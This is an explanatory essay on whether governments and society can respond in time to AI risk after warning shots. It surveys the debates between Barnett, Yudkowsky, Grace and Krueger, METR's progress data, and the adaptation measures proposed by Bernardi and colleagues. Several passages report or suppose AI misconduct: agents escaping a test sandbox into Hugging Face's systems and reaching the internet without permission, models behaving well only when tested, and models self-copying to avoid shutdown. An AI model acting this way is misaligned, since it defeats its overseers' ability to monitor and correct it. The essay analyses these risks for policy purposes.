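# Whether society can adapt to AI risk after warnings, and why policy departs from expert risk estimates

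## What counts as a warning, an adaptation and a response in time

Advanced AI systems could cause much greater harm than they have so far, through deliberate misuse, accidents, or people losing control of them. Some people expect governments, companies and the public to avert a catastrophe by responding as these dangers become visible. Others expect time to run out before an adequate response is in place.

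Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, expects society to react, while the 2026 essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* finds it quite plausible that no warning will ever produce an appropriate response. Part of the dispute is over the word "warning". One person who predicts a warning means a worrying test result and another means mass death, and they can argue for a long time without noticing the difference.

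### Warnings and warning shots

A warning is any evidence that raises concern about a larger future AI harm, whether or not any damage has occurred. A laboratory test in which a model deceives its operators can be a warning, and so can a cyberattack. A warning shot is a warning in the form of a harmful or nearly harmful event. Writers differ on how much harm the event must do.

In the narrow sense, a warning has to be a disaster. *Warning shot*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines the term as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by making people worry more about later catastrophes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, describes a similar event, a limited disaster that serves as AI's Chernobyl.

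The wide use of "warning shot" does not require a disaster. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, which traces the term in this field to a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives an example in which an AI system tries to break out of its safeguards, but its operators catch it before it does any harm. That is a warning shot only in the wide sense. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the term in this sense in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) for an event of July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

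Applied strictly, the narrow definition excludes some of the events most often cited as warning shots. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that shaped policy on earlier technologies, rates the harm from the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island as too small to measure, and the harm from Chernobyl as catastrophic only locally. Neither was a global catastrophe, yet AISafety.info lists Three Mile Island as a notable warning shot, and "Chernobyl moment" is nearly a stock phrase. The catalogue also lists several related terms, including "fire alarm", an event after which everybody knows that action is due and knows that others know it too, and notes that people use all these terms inconsistently. How likely a forecast of warning shots is to come true therefore depends on the definition. The Hugging Face intrusion already fulfils the forecast under the wide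 definition but leaves it open under the narrow one.

Both definitions mention concern, so an event seems to count as a warning shot only if people react to it. That would make "warning shots make people worry" true by definition and useless as a prediction. The essayist Gwern made a related point in 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had misbehaved in public. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* reports Gwern's view that a warning shot is a conclusion observers draw rather than a fact they observe. One person may see a sign of worse to come where another sees a small bug with an easy fix. A less demanding definition avoids the circularity by counting evidence as a warning if it gives at least some informed observers more reason for concern. Whether officials, executives or voters come to share that concern is then an empirical question.

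### Adaptation and the response window

The literature on AI uses "adaptation" more strictly than everyday speech, where it can mean any sensible response to a danger. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: developers create a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a risky way, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two stages by changing which AI capabilities developers create or who can use them. Adaptation acts on the later stages and takes the capability and its spread as given.

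Bernardi and colleagues use the running example of an AI model that writes convincing fraudulent emails, which a criminal uses to get into a company's files. The developer could train the model to refuse such requests or limit who has access to it, which are both capability-modifying measures. The company could adapt by training its staff to recognise the emails and letting very few people open the sensitive files. Climate policy has the same distinction between cutting emissions and building for a warmer world. Adaptation can happen before or after any harm occurs. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and checking the results.

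The distinction matters because people with different aims can disagree about whether society responded to a warning at all. Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down a water system and the government pays for better defences at every utility. That is successful adaptation under the definition above. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which aims to halt the development of ever more capable AI, treats this kind of outcome as one way a warning can fail, because effort goes into resilience while development continues. A "response" can therefore be an adaptation, a capability-modifying intervention or both, and whether it is adequate depends on which catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

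A response must also take effect within the response window, the period in which it can still prevent the catastrophe in question. A society can miss this window even if every step moves at a reasonable speed. Suppose the window closes 24 months after a warning. Investigators need 3 months to establish what happened and 4 more to agree on the cause. A legislature then takes 12 months to pass a law, and a regulator needs another 9 to hire staff and begin enforcement. The measure takes effect after 28 months, 4 months too late.

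The time to respond can also run out before anyone sees harm, and it can run out at different times for different measures. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and run the model, and nobody can recall it. It is then too late to control who has the capability, but there may still be time to protect the targets it threatens.

### Recoverable and unrecoverable outcomes

Discussions of AI catastrophe often fail to distinguish between outcomes that leave very different room for learning. One such outcome is a large but recoverable disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets its threshold at this level, defining an AI catastrophe as an event that kills or injures people or destroys property at least as extensively as a major natural disaster. The paper builds on China's emergency law, which ends with a phase of recovery and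 reconstruction. That phase assumes that people and institutions survive to rebuild. They can also hold an inquiry, change the rules and prepare better for the next disaster.

Humanity cannot learn to prevent extinction by trial and error, because nobody would survive to adapt. Protections therefore have to be in place beforehand, and the evidence for them has to come from arguments, tests or smaller events.

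Permanent loss of human control lies between these outcomes and is easy to mistake for either. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual version in which companies, governments and armies hand over decisions because AI systems seem to make them better or more cheaply, until AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them effectively. People would still be alive, and many might understand exactly what had gone wrong, but they would no longer be able to correct it. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents escaped their operators' control in July 2026, the company then stopped them, which makes that loss of control recoverable and something to learn from.

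An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any collapse from which humanity does not recover. Bernardi and colleagues note that losing control to AI systems with harmful goals could be one.

A society can learn from a recoverable disaster, but it won't necessarily do so. The disaster can even use up the time needed for a response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a scenario in which a severe pandemic occupies governments while AI development continues at nearly its previous pace. By the time the society recovers from the pandemic, it is too late to respond to a worse threat.

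### From a warning to a working measure

Between a warning and a safer society lie six steps, each of which depends on the one before:

1. A warning occurs.
2. People who can act on it, or can alert those who can, notice it.
3. They attribute it to AI.
4. They decide to do something.
5. Companies or public bodies carry the decision out.
6. The measure works.

If any link breaks, the response to that warning fails. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* has a checklist that overlaps with much of this chain. The checklist covers whether an event is likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and unexpected, whether people blame AI for it, whether it turns them against further AI development, and whether advocates have a policy ready. These items mostly concern the steps before a decision. The last two links deserve as much attention, because a law doesn't protect people unless it is enforced.

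People disagree about whether a warning will occur before AI systems can cause an existential catastrophe. If one does, the people who see it may have no duty to tell anybody. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) examines the reporting rules in the European Union's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, and finds that most of them apply only once harm has happened. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may see the theft but never learn what the thief does with the model. The paper argues for raising the alarm before harm when three conditions all hold: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

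Attribution is harder for AI than for many older hazards. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's role in a harm is often far more indirect and diffuse than tobacco's role in disease. Attribution would be especially hard for a pandemic. Scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI's help might carry no trace of that help. Governments can also act on a mistaken attribution. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that preceded Europe's turn against genetically modified crops, although the disease had little to do with them. When a response follows from a wrong diagnosis, there is less reason to expect it to address the actual danger.

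A warning can be noticed and understood without prompting a timely response, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team at OpenAI had seen an agent use an improvised message board in May, and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents on the message board, so they knew that AI was the cause, but they judged that the test did not need to stop. The intrusion came in July. OpenAI has since conceded that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI had the evidence on its own machines and the authority to halt the test at once. A national government that depends on a company's report is in a worse position to respond, though it may also have less reason to let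 the test continue.

Decisions are not always carried out successfully. Britain had founded a public institute to evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but Bernardi and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had not received access to them before release. One reported reason was the difficulty of coordinating with similar institutes in several countries. A measure can also fail even when everyone carries it out. For example, a rule that developers must build in safeguards does little against a small team that has the model's parameters and can remove the safeguards cheaply.

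If each of the six links has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, a single warning leads to a working measure only about 53% of the time. With three warnings that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one leads to such a measure rises to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but people do disagree about how many chances there will be, and optimists tend to picture many warnings and many attempts. Independence is the weak assumption, because a government that lacks the staff to enforce one rule will probably lack the staff for the next. The attempts also help only if enough of them fit inside the response window.

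The chain describes adaptation *after a warning*, but a society also has protections it built earlier or for other reasons. Backup generators keep a hospital running after a cyberattack even if no one learns that AI wrote the code.

### When estimates of the risk differ

A risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI causes a defined catastrophe by a stated date. Two estimates are directly comparable only if they use the same catastrophe and date. If one person estimates the chance of a disaster on the scale of an earthquake and another estimates the chance of human extinction, their numbers can be far apart without the two disagreeing. An estimate can also include a guess about society's response, so someone with a low estimate may think AI is fairly harmless, or may think it is very dangerous but expect regulation to contain it.

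Suppose two people estimate the risk of the same catastrophe by the same date, one at 20% and the other at 0.1%. If they can still agree about regulation, a legislature could act while their dispute over the risk goes on. If they can't, policy has to wait until one persuades the other, and warnings may not be enough to persuade them. The forum discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics said that even a series of AI disasters with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage would move their estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25%.

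## Arguments over whether visible risks bring a response in time

### The case that society will respond

In a 2023 essay, Barnett disputed a premise he found in many accounts of AI catastrophe, which he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. In these accounts, governments and the public notice the danger too late or do little about it, unless a few safety researchers intervene. One of his examples is a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn in which somebody uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as it would forget an oil spill.

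Stefan Schubert doubted the comparison with oil spills in a comment that Barnett quotes. He argued that people understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't make them expect many more. An AI-made virus would come from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year, and Schubert expected that to frighten people much more. Barnett thought events in 2023 had strengthened Schubert's argument. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Britain had held a summit on AI safety, and leading AI scientists had signed a statement naming extinction as a risk. This happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had little economic effect.

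Barnett gives three premises for expecting society to keep responding to AI risk. The first is that people think ahead and often, though not always, rely on well-informed experts. The second is that AI capabilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to study each generation of models and demonstrate how it can fail. The third is that people naturally care about not being killed by AI, so attention to safety doesn't depend on a small movement.

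The argument depends mostly on its premise about gradual growth. Experts can't give good advice about a failure they haven't been able to study, and even a worried public needs time to get a law passed. Barnett also relies on gradual growth in discussing deception by AI systems. If deception turns out to be extremely hard to detect, he expects researchers to show this by building models that deceive, and regulators to adjust as the evidence accumulates.

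Barnett gives a 60 to 90% probability that before 2035 the United States will adopt AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Tests for deception might place a model in a simulated situation, alter its parameters and then question it, use a second model as a lie detector, or examine its internal workings. Barnett doesn't claim that any of these methods is foolproof. He also accepts that controlling advanced AI might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation, though he sees no strong evidence for that. A catastrophe could therefore follow even if his forecast comes true.

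Barnett worries more about bad rules than about having none. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a US law that made it illegal to bypass copy protection even where the copying itself broke no law. Some critics think the act had little effect on piracy but discouraged cryptography research and so weakened computer security. Barnett expects substantial regulation of AI to come anyway, so he concludes that people concerned about AI should focus on making it well aimed.

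Political attention to AI risk has since both fallen and risen. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by 2025–2026 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions, although real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. He partly blames a backlash against sensational warnings. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on government testing of frontier models, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the arrangement as voluntary. Barnett predicted mandatory requirements by 2035, so that forecast could still come true. His expectation that rules would grow stricter as capabilities rose has been less accurate so far.

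### The missing fire alarm

The best-known argument on the other side is older, and comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He argues that no event will make it common knowledge that the time to act has come. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call Yudkowsky the central figure of the AI safety community.

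The argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors feigning indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so people try to appear calm while checking how others are reacting, and they see others who also look calm.

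In his view, a fire alarm breaks this deadlock by making it socially safe to leave. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false, but people walk out anyway because they know they won't look foolish. Signs of approaching AGI are more like the smoke, because people can always dispute them. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could conclude either that AI had advanced or that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.

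Experts may not settle such disputes, because many of them judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Yudkowsky notes that Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers whose joint forecast depended heavily on the wording of the question. It gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people in 44 years, but in 121 years when the question was about every *occupation*.

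Yudkowsky also proposes what he calls the law of continued failure. He argues that a country careless enough to protect all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become competent after thieves expose a hundred million of them, because a country able to respond well to that disaster would probably have chosen better passwords beforehand. If this holds for AI, a government that ignores good evidence now will probably mishandle better evidence later. The law is a rule of thumb, and Yudkowsky supports it with an illustration rather than a count of cases.

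Barnett replies that the thesis belonged to a wider picture in which AI would have almost no visible effect until the end. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that would then improve itself within weeks or hours. Barnett thinks that scenario, at least in its literal form, is very unlikely now that AI companies sell their systems to the public. His reply weakens the prediction that there will be little to see, but it doesn't address the smoke experiment, in which the students could all see the smoke.

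Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, disputes the lesson of the experiment. She describes a rerun in which a real fire alarm also rang, and people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. If alarms don't reliably free people from group paralysis, people must usually escape danger in some other way. Grace thinks evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. She admits that the process is not obviously enough to deal with AI risk.

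Grace and Yudkowsky therefore agree that society will react more slowly than the evidence warrants. Grace expects concern to build over time, while Yudkowsky expects it to stay roughly where it is until AGI arrives. Events in September 2026 support Grace. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's head of alignment agreed that the belief was sincere and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Fortune (2026) called it the first time an AI warning had truly gone mainstream. But a widely heard warning does not make it common knowledge that it is time to act, and Yudkowsky predicted that disagreement would continue even after such talk became respectable.

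### Near misses and what people learn from them

Some people expect many warnings because weak models will attempt dangerous things and fail before stronger ones succeed. Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, doubts that anyone will recognise these failures as warnings. People have to infer that an event is a warning, so the same near miss can alarm one person and convince another that the danger is exaggerated, since nothing bad happened.

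Early failures will also tend to look incompetent. Gwern compares them to a small child who threatens to kill someone, which adults find funny because they know the child will grow up into a normal moral adult. But people laughed at threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot because they knew it couldn't carry them out. Developers patch the fault, users joke about it, and by the time it happens again, it is no longer news. Safety engineers call this pattern normalization of deviance. People break a rule or ignore a fault, nothing bad follows, and they take this as proof that the practice is safe. This is why investigators of plane crashes and industrial explosions usually find a long series of earlier warnings.

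The evidence an expert asks for can also come too late to be useful. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports that one researcher, when asked what would change their mind, answered that an AI would have to take control of a data centre. The discussion also cites a forecasting study in which the finding that would have moved sceptics most was an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. That finding would have raised their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they would still have thought catastrophe very unlikely.

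In a comment on the essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, one reader argued that accidents matter mainly because they give engineers a real case to study, so society can learn from ordinary AI failures without any political awakening. Airlines became safe this way, through detailed investigation of crashes by people who already wanted flying to be safe.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reject the comparison in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular wires, a leaky cooling line and the pure oxygen in the cabin. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, and nobody can say exactly what went wrong inside the model. The contrast is fair for the underlying cause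 of a fault but less fair for the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, which engineers can examine and repair as they would in any other system.

### Eight conditions for a successful warning shot

The 2026 LessWrong post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives eight conditions for a warning shot to succeed, which it defines as producing an effective response to the threat of superintelligence (AI more capable than all humans). The post favours a halt to frontier development. The table lists the conditions and applies them to the post's leading case, a pandemic caused with AI's help.

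| Condition | What it requires | An AI-caused pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible on current knowledge | Plausible: AI already lets more people attempt dangerous work on pathogens, and safeguards are imperfect |
| Timely | It happens while a response can still prevent catastrophe | Doubtful: the pandemic could absorb governments while AI development continues |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
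| Sudden | Its effects arrive within a short period | Yes |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people had thought plausible | Yes |
| Attributed | People believe AI caused it, rightly or wrongly | Doubtful: the origin and AI's role may both stay unknown |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Unlikely: AI would probably be part of the cure |
| Response available | Advocates have a workable policy ready | The post leaves this out of its analysis, since it depends little on the event |

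A pandemic best fits what people usually imagine as a warning shot, but AI's role in causing it could be hard to establish afterwards. An AI company could in principle search its records for the conversations that helped the attacker, but it may not have kept them, and it might prefer to hide its part in the disaster. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models, or use an open-weight model, which leaves no record with any provider.

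Even a correct diagnosis might not produce opposition to AI. Companies have long advertised AI's benefits for medicine, and doctors and researchers would use it against the new disease. Governments could also use it to watch for suspicious orders of synthetic DNA. Both uses are reasonable, and both are reasons to develop and adopt AI faster. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if a terrorist got help by tricking a model, its developer could answer that a more intelligent model would have detected the trick.

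Other events meet some criteria but not others. An attack on critical infrastructure is easier to attribute to AI, because investigators can sometimes recognise AI by how fast the attacker changes code. But the post warns that people may get used to such attacks as they grow more frequent and severe. It also says that disruption of daily life impresses people more than technical skill. A 2021 ransomware attack on a US fuel company caused queues at petrol stations and led the White House to get involved, while attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

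Military uses of AI are even less likely to cause a backlash, since an army that sees a rival's AI succeed will want its own.

The post's pessimism about warning shots depends on which response is meant. A halt to frontier development needs strong hostility to AI, while a law requiring testing might pass with much less. The conditions also describe a single event that changes policy by itself. The post acknowledges that governments might instead change policy through several smaller events and a series of imperfect laws, but leaves open whether there would be time.

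### How the response window could close

At least five developments could end the period in which a response still works.

When AI capability grows rapidly, a regulator may spend years writing rules for one generation of models and find several newer generations in use when the rules take effect. Rapid growth also shortens the period when models are capable enough to alarm people but too weak to do lasting damage. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the warnings will grow in proportion to the danger, writing that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

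If models speed up the work of building better models, and those models speed it up again, AI progress can accelerate without more staff. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Its early stages would take place inside a few companies, among unreleased models, so outsiders would see the results only after part of the time available to respond had passed.

Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights (its parameters), and theft can have the same result. A model could also copy itself to outside computers. A pause would then no longer be enough, according to David Krueger, whom Common Dreams lists as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI risk. Governments would have to find or contain every copy to be confident of stopping a rogue system.

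The more that hospitals, companies and armies rely on AI, the harder it is to switch off, and there is no clear point at which doing so becomes too disruptive. People who depend on a system also have a reason to judge its failures leniently. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* cites the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data with AI models to help select targets. An estimated 80,000 personnel use it, and some operators reportedly become less sceptical as they work with AI.

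A model might behave well whenever it detects a test and differently afterwards. Developers and regulators would then see fewer warnings as the model became better at concealment, and could take the decline as proof of safety. When Barnett asked Oliver Habryka which policies he still expected governments not to adopt, Habryka named evaluations that work even when models deceive in this way. Barnett doubts that superficial tests would reassure people for long. His view depends on researchers being able to produce clear examples of deception while models are still weak enough to be caught.

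Rapid growth in capability and AI-driven research also leave less time to deal with the other developments, so the speed of AI progress is the most important factual disagreement between Barnett and his critics.

### How fast AI was progressing in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon": how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months.

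At that rate, task length would double seven times in the 28 months that the regulator in the previous section's invented example needs to put a measure into effect. Models could then complete tasks 128 times as long. If doubling took eight months, the tasks would be about 11 times as long. Longer tasks are not proportionally more dangerous, but a rule written around today's models would be out of date in either case.

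The time horizon has known weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, and it means that a steady doubling time represents more progress once horizons exceed 30 minutes than it did before.

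METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

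In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models complete much shorter tasks at these companies than on benchmarks, because real work is messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam also says the gap is widening. If he is right, society has more time to respond than the charts suggest, at least to dangers that require AI to do long, poorly defined work by itself.

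The main evidence for acceleration comes from internal Anthropic data from August to October 2026, which METR examined. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, again with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Staff told METR that they still used the models mainly as assistants and that AI seldom did research entirely by itself.

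The range of 1.3 to 3 makes a large difference to anyone trying to respond. Governments that planned on having 24 months, based on the earlier pace of progress, would have about 18 months at 1.3 times the speed, 12 months at twice the speed and 8 months at three times.

METR's estimate falls just short of establishing a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR also warned that the figure could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Infobae reports that in informal polls Anthropic's employees claimed to work up to 12 times faster with the latest model, but METR gave these polls very little weight. An individual can write code much faster without the whole company advancing at that speed.

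Forecasters had expected AI research to speed up less than it did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that gains on well-defined tasks will carry over to choosing research directions and judging results, where models were weak in METR's November tests.

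Naam and METR measured different things, so both can be right. Hacking into a computer system is closer to the tasks on which models improve fastest, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. Society may therefore have little time to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks, even if AI remains poor at independent research for years.

The Anthropic study poses another problem for Barnett, whose argument requires that capabilities grow *noticeably*. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at released models can still argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that researchers on both sides had doubts about how to interpret the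 data. The public could see progress throughout 2026, but mainly insiders could see the change in its speed, and they could not agree on what it meant.

### Acting without a disaster

Krueger offers a third view in his August 2026 post *Warning Shots: A Theory*. He accepts that society might get no warning shot before a catastrophe but argues that it doesn't need one. In his experience, concern about AI has grown steadily for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks the remaining problem is that many people aren't paying attention or don't understand the situation. Public statements and smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, can help with that. Job losses could also create the political will to stop AI, even without a loss-of-control incident.

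Krueger mainly argues that people who expect governments to wait for a disaster are thinking of hazards that did not threaten the politicians in charge. With those hazards, a minister could put off a safety rule until after an accident and survive the delay, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including the minister. Krueger expects leaders who understand this to treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power, and he cites the early response to nuclear weapons as the closest precedent.

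Krueger's argument depends on leaders coming to understand the risk. The smoke experiment Yudkowsky cites gives a reason to doubt that they will, because the students' own safety was at stake too. The comparison with war also raises a problem, because governments that fear a rival often build more weapons. Similarly, a leader who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone, but that a rival will build it regardless, may decide to build it first.

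A reader of Krueger's post made a different objection, arguing that most people's beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens. On this view, logic alone won't persuade the public or its leaders that AI threatens their lives. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives a small personal example. Its author kept eating a bad diet despite knowing it was unhealthy, but changed almost immediately after a blood test showed high levels of fat, because the numbers made the future feel real.

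The reader nevertheless agreed with Krueger that nobody has to die first, because an experience can be visceral without being real. The reader proposed realistic scenarios, films and perhaps a video game about AI catastrophe. These would reach people sooner than a disaster, but would be easier to dismiss as fiction.

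## Which AI harms adaptation can reduce

A government that takes a warning seriously can try to control which AI capabilities exist and who has them, or it can prepare society to live with them. Bernardi and colleagues argue that governments will have to rely more on preparation as AI becomes cheaper to build. They cite an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

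A regulator that tried to control every model above a fixed level of capability would have more developers to watch each year, perhaps eventually including private individuals. Controls on capability also block good uses. A developer could remove a model's knowledge of virology to hinder bioterrorists, but students and medical researchers would lose it too.

Adaptation avoids both problems, but it works much better against some harms than others. Its effectiveness depends largely on how many attacks have to succeed to cause catastrophic damage, and on whether anyone can repair that damage.

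### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe five stages on the path to harm from AI. Adaptation can intervene before the last three, which are use, initial harm and impact. *Avoidance* makes harmful uses of AI rarer by making them harder or more costly. *Defence* makes a harmful use less likely to cause an initial harm. *Remedy* reduces the impact after the initial harm.

A company can reduce the harm from AI-written fraudulent emails by making its employees' contact details hard to find (avoidance), training employees to recognise the emails (defence), and planting false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). The threat of prison counts as avoidance because it deters people, even though the punishment itself comes last.

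Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to terrorists who use AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. As avoidance measures, countries could agree to track and prosecute attackers together, and governments could get better at spotting intruders in important systems before they do damage. Small groups may fear retaliation less than states do, so detection probably helps more than the threat of punishment.

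Infrastructure operators can defend themselves by using AI to find and patch their own security flaws, and by warning each other about attacks so that the same method doesn't work on another utility. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure this way because they expected AI tools that find flaws to spread. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid, and compensation schemes that share the cost.

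Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples of how to search for options, without claiming that any of them works well. They want governments to measure the effect of whatever they adopt.

Some invented numbers show how the three kinds of adaptation combine. Suppose attackers plan 1,000 equally damaging attacks. Avoidance removes 30% of them, which leaves 700. Defence stops 80% of those, so 140 succeed. Remedy halves the damage from each success, so the total equals the damage from 70 attacks without any adaptation, or 7% of the original harm:

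0.70 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.07

If the harm cannot be undone, remedy cannot reduce it, and 14% of the original harm remains. Both results assume that the number of planned attacks stays the same. If AI makes attacks so easy that attackers plan 10,000 of them, the same three measures leave 70% of the original harm.

### When institutions hand decisions to AI

Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control that can happen without anyone intending harm. AI could eventually replace even board members and military commanders. Reliance on AI can lead to more reliance, because as the systems produce work and records that people find hard to check, institutions bring in AI auditors to check them. The initial harm is the loss of effective human oversight, and the impact could be a series of bad decisions or, at worst, a permanent loss of human control.

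Avoidance here means keeping AI out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials before they approve a drug. As a defence, the law could require a human to approve certain decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. Auditors could examine important AI decisions before anyone acts on them, and the law could protect whistleblowers. The remedy is for a government agency to remove harmful AI systems from their roles, just as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers.

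These measures only work if people can still judge the AI's work and overrule it. Requiring an official's signature protects nobody if the official always signs, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that people may defer too readily to machines. Remedy requires even more, because the agency must still have the power to remove the system. Adaptation therefore depends mostly on early avoidance, while institutions can still refuse to hand over a decision.

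One proposed defence is to invest heavily in making AI systems act as people wish even where people can't supervise them. This is hardly adaptation by the paper's definition, because it would change the AI rather than the society around it. It is also the proposed defence that a society would need most once supervision had failed.

### The adaptation buffer

Defences take time to build, and the time available depends partly on how fast a dangerous capability spreads. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of risky models and requiring technical safeguards. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner responds to them in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that a single AI-assisted attack could kill thousands or even millions of people, but she thinks that trying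 to restrict access indefinitely would fail and become more and more invasive as it failed.

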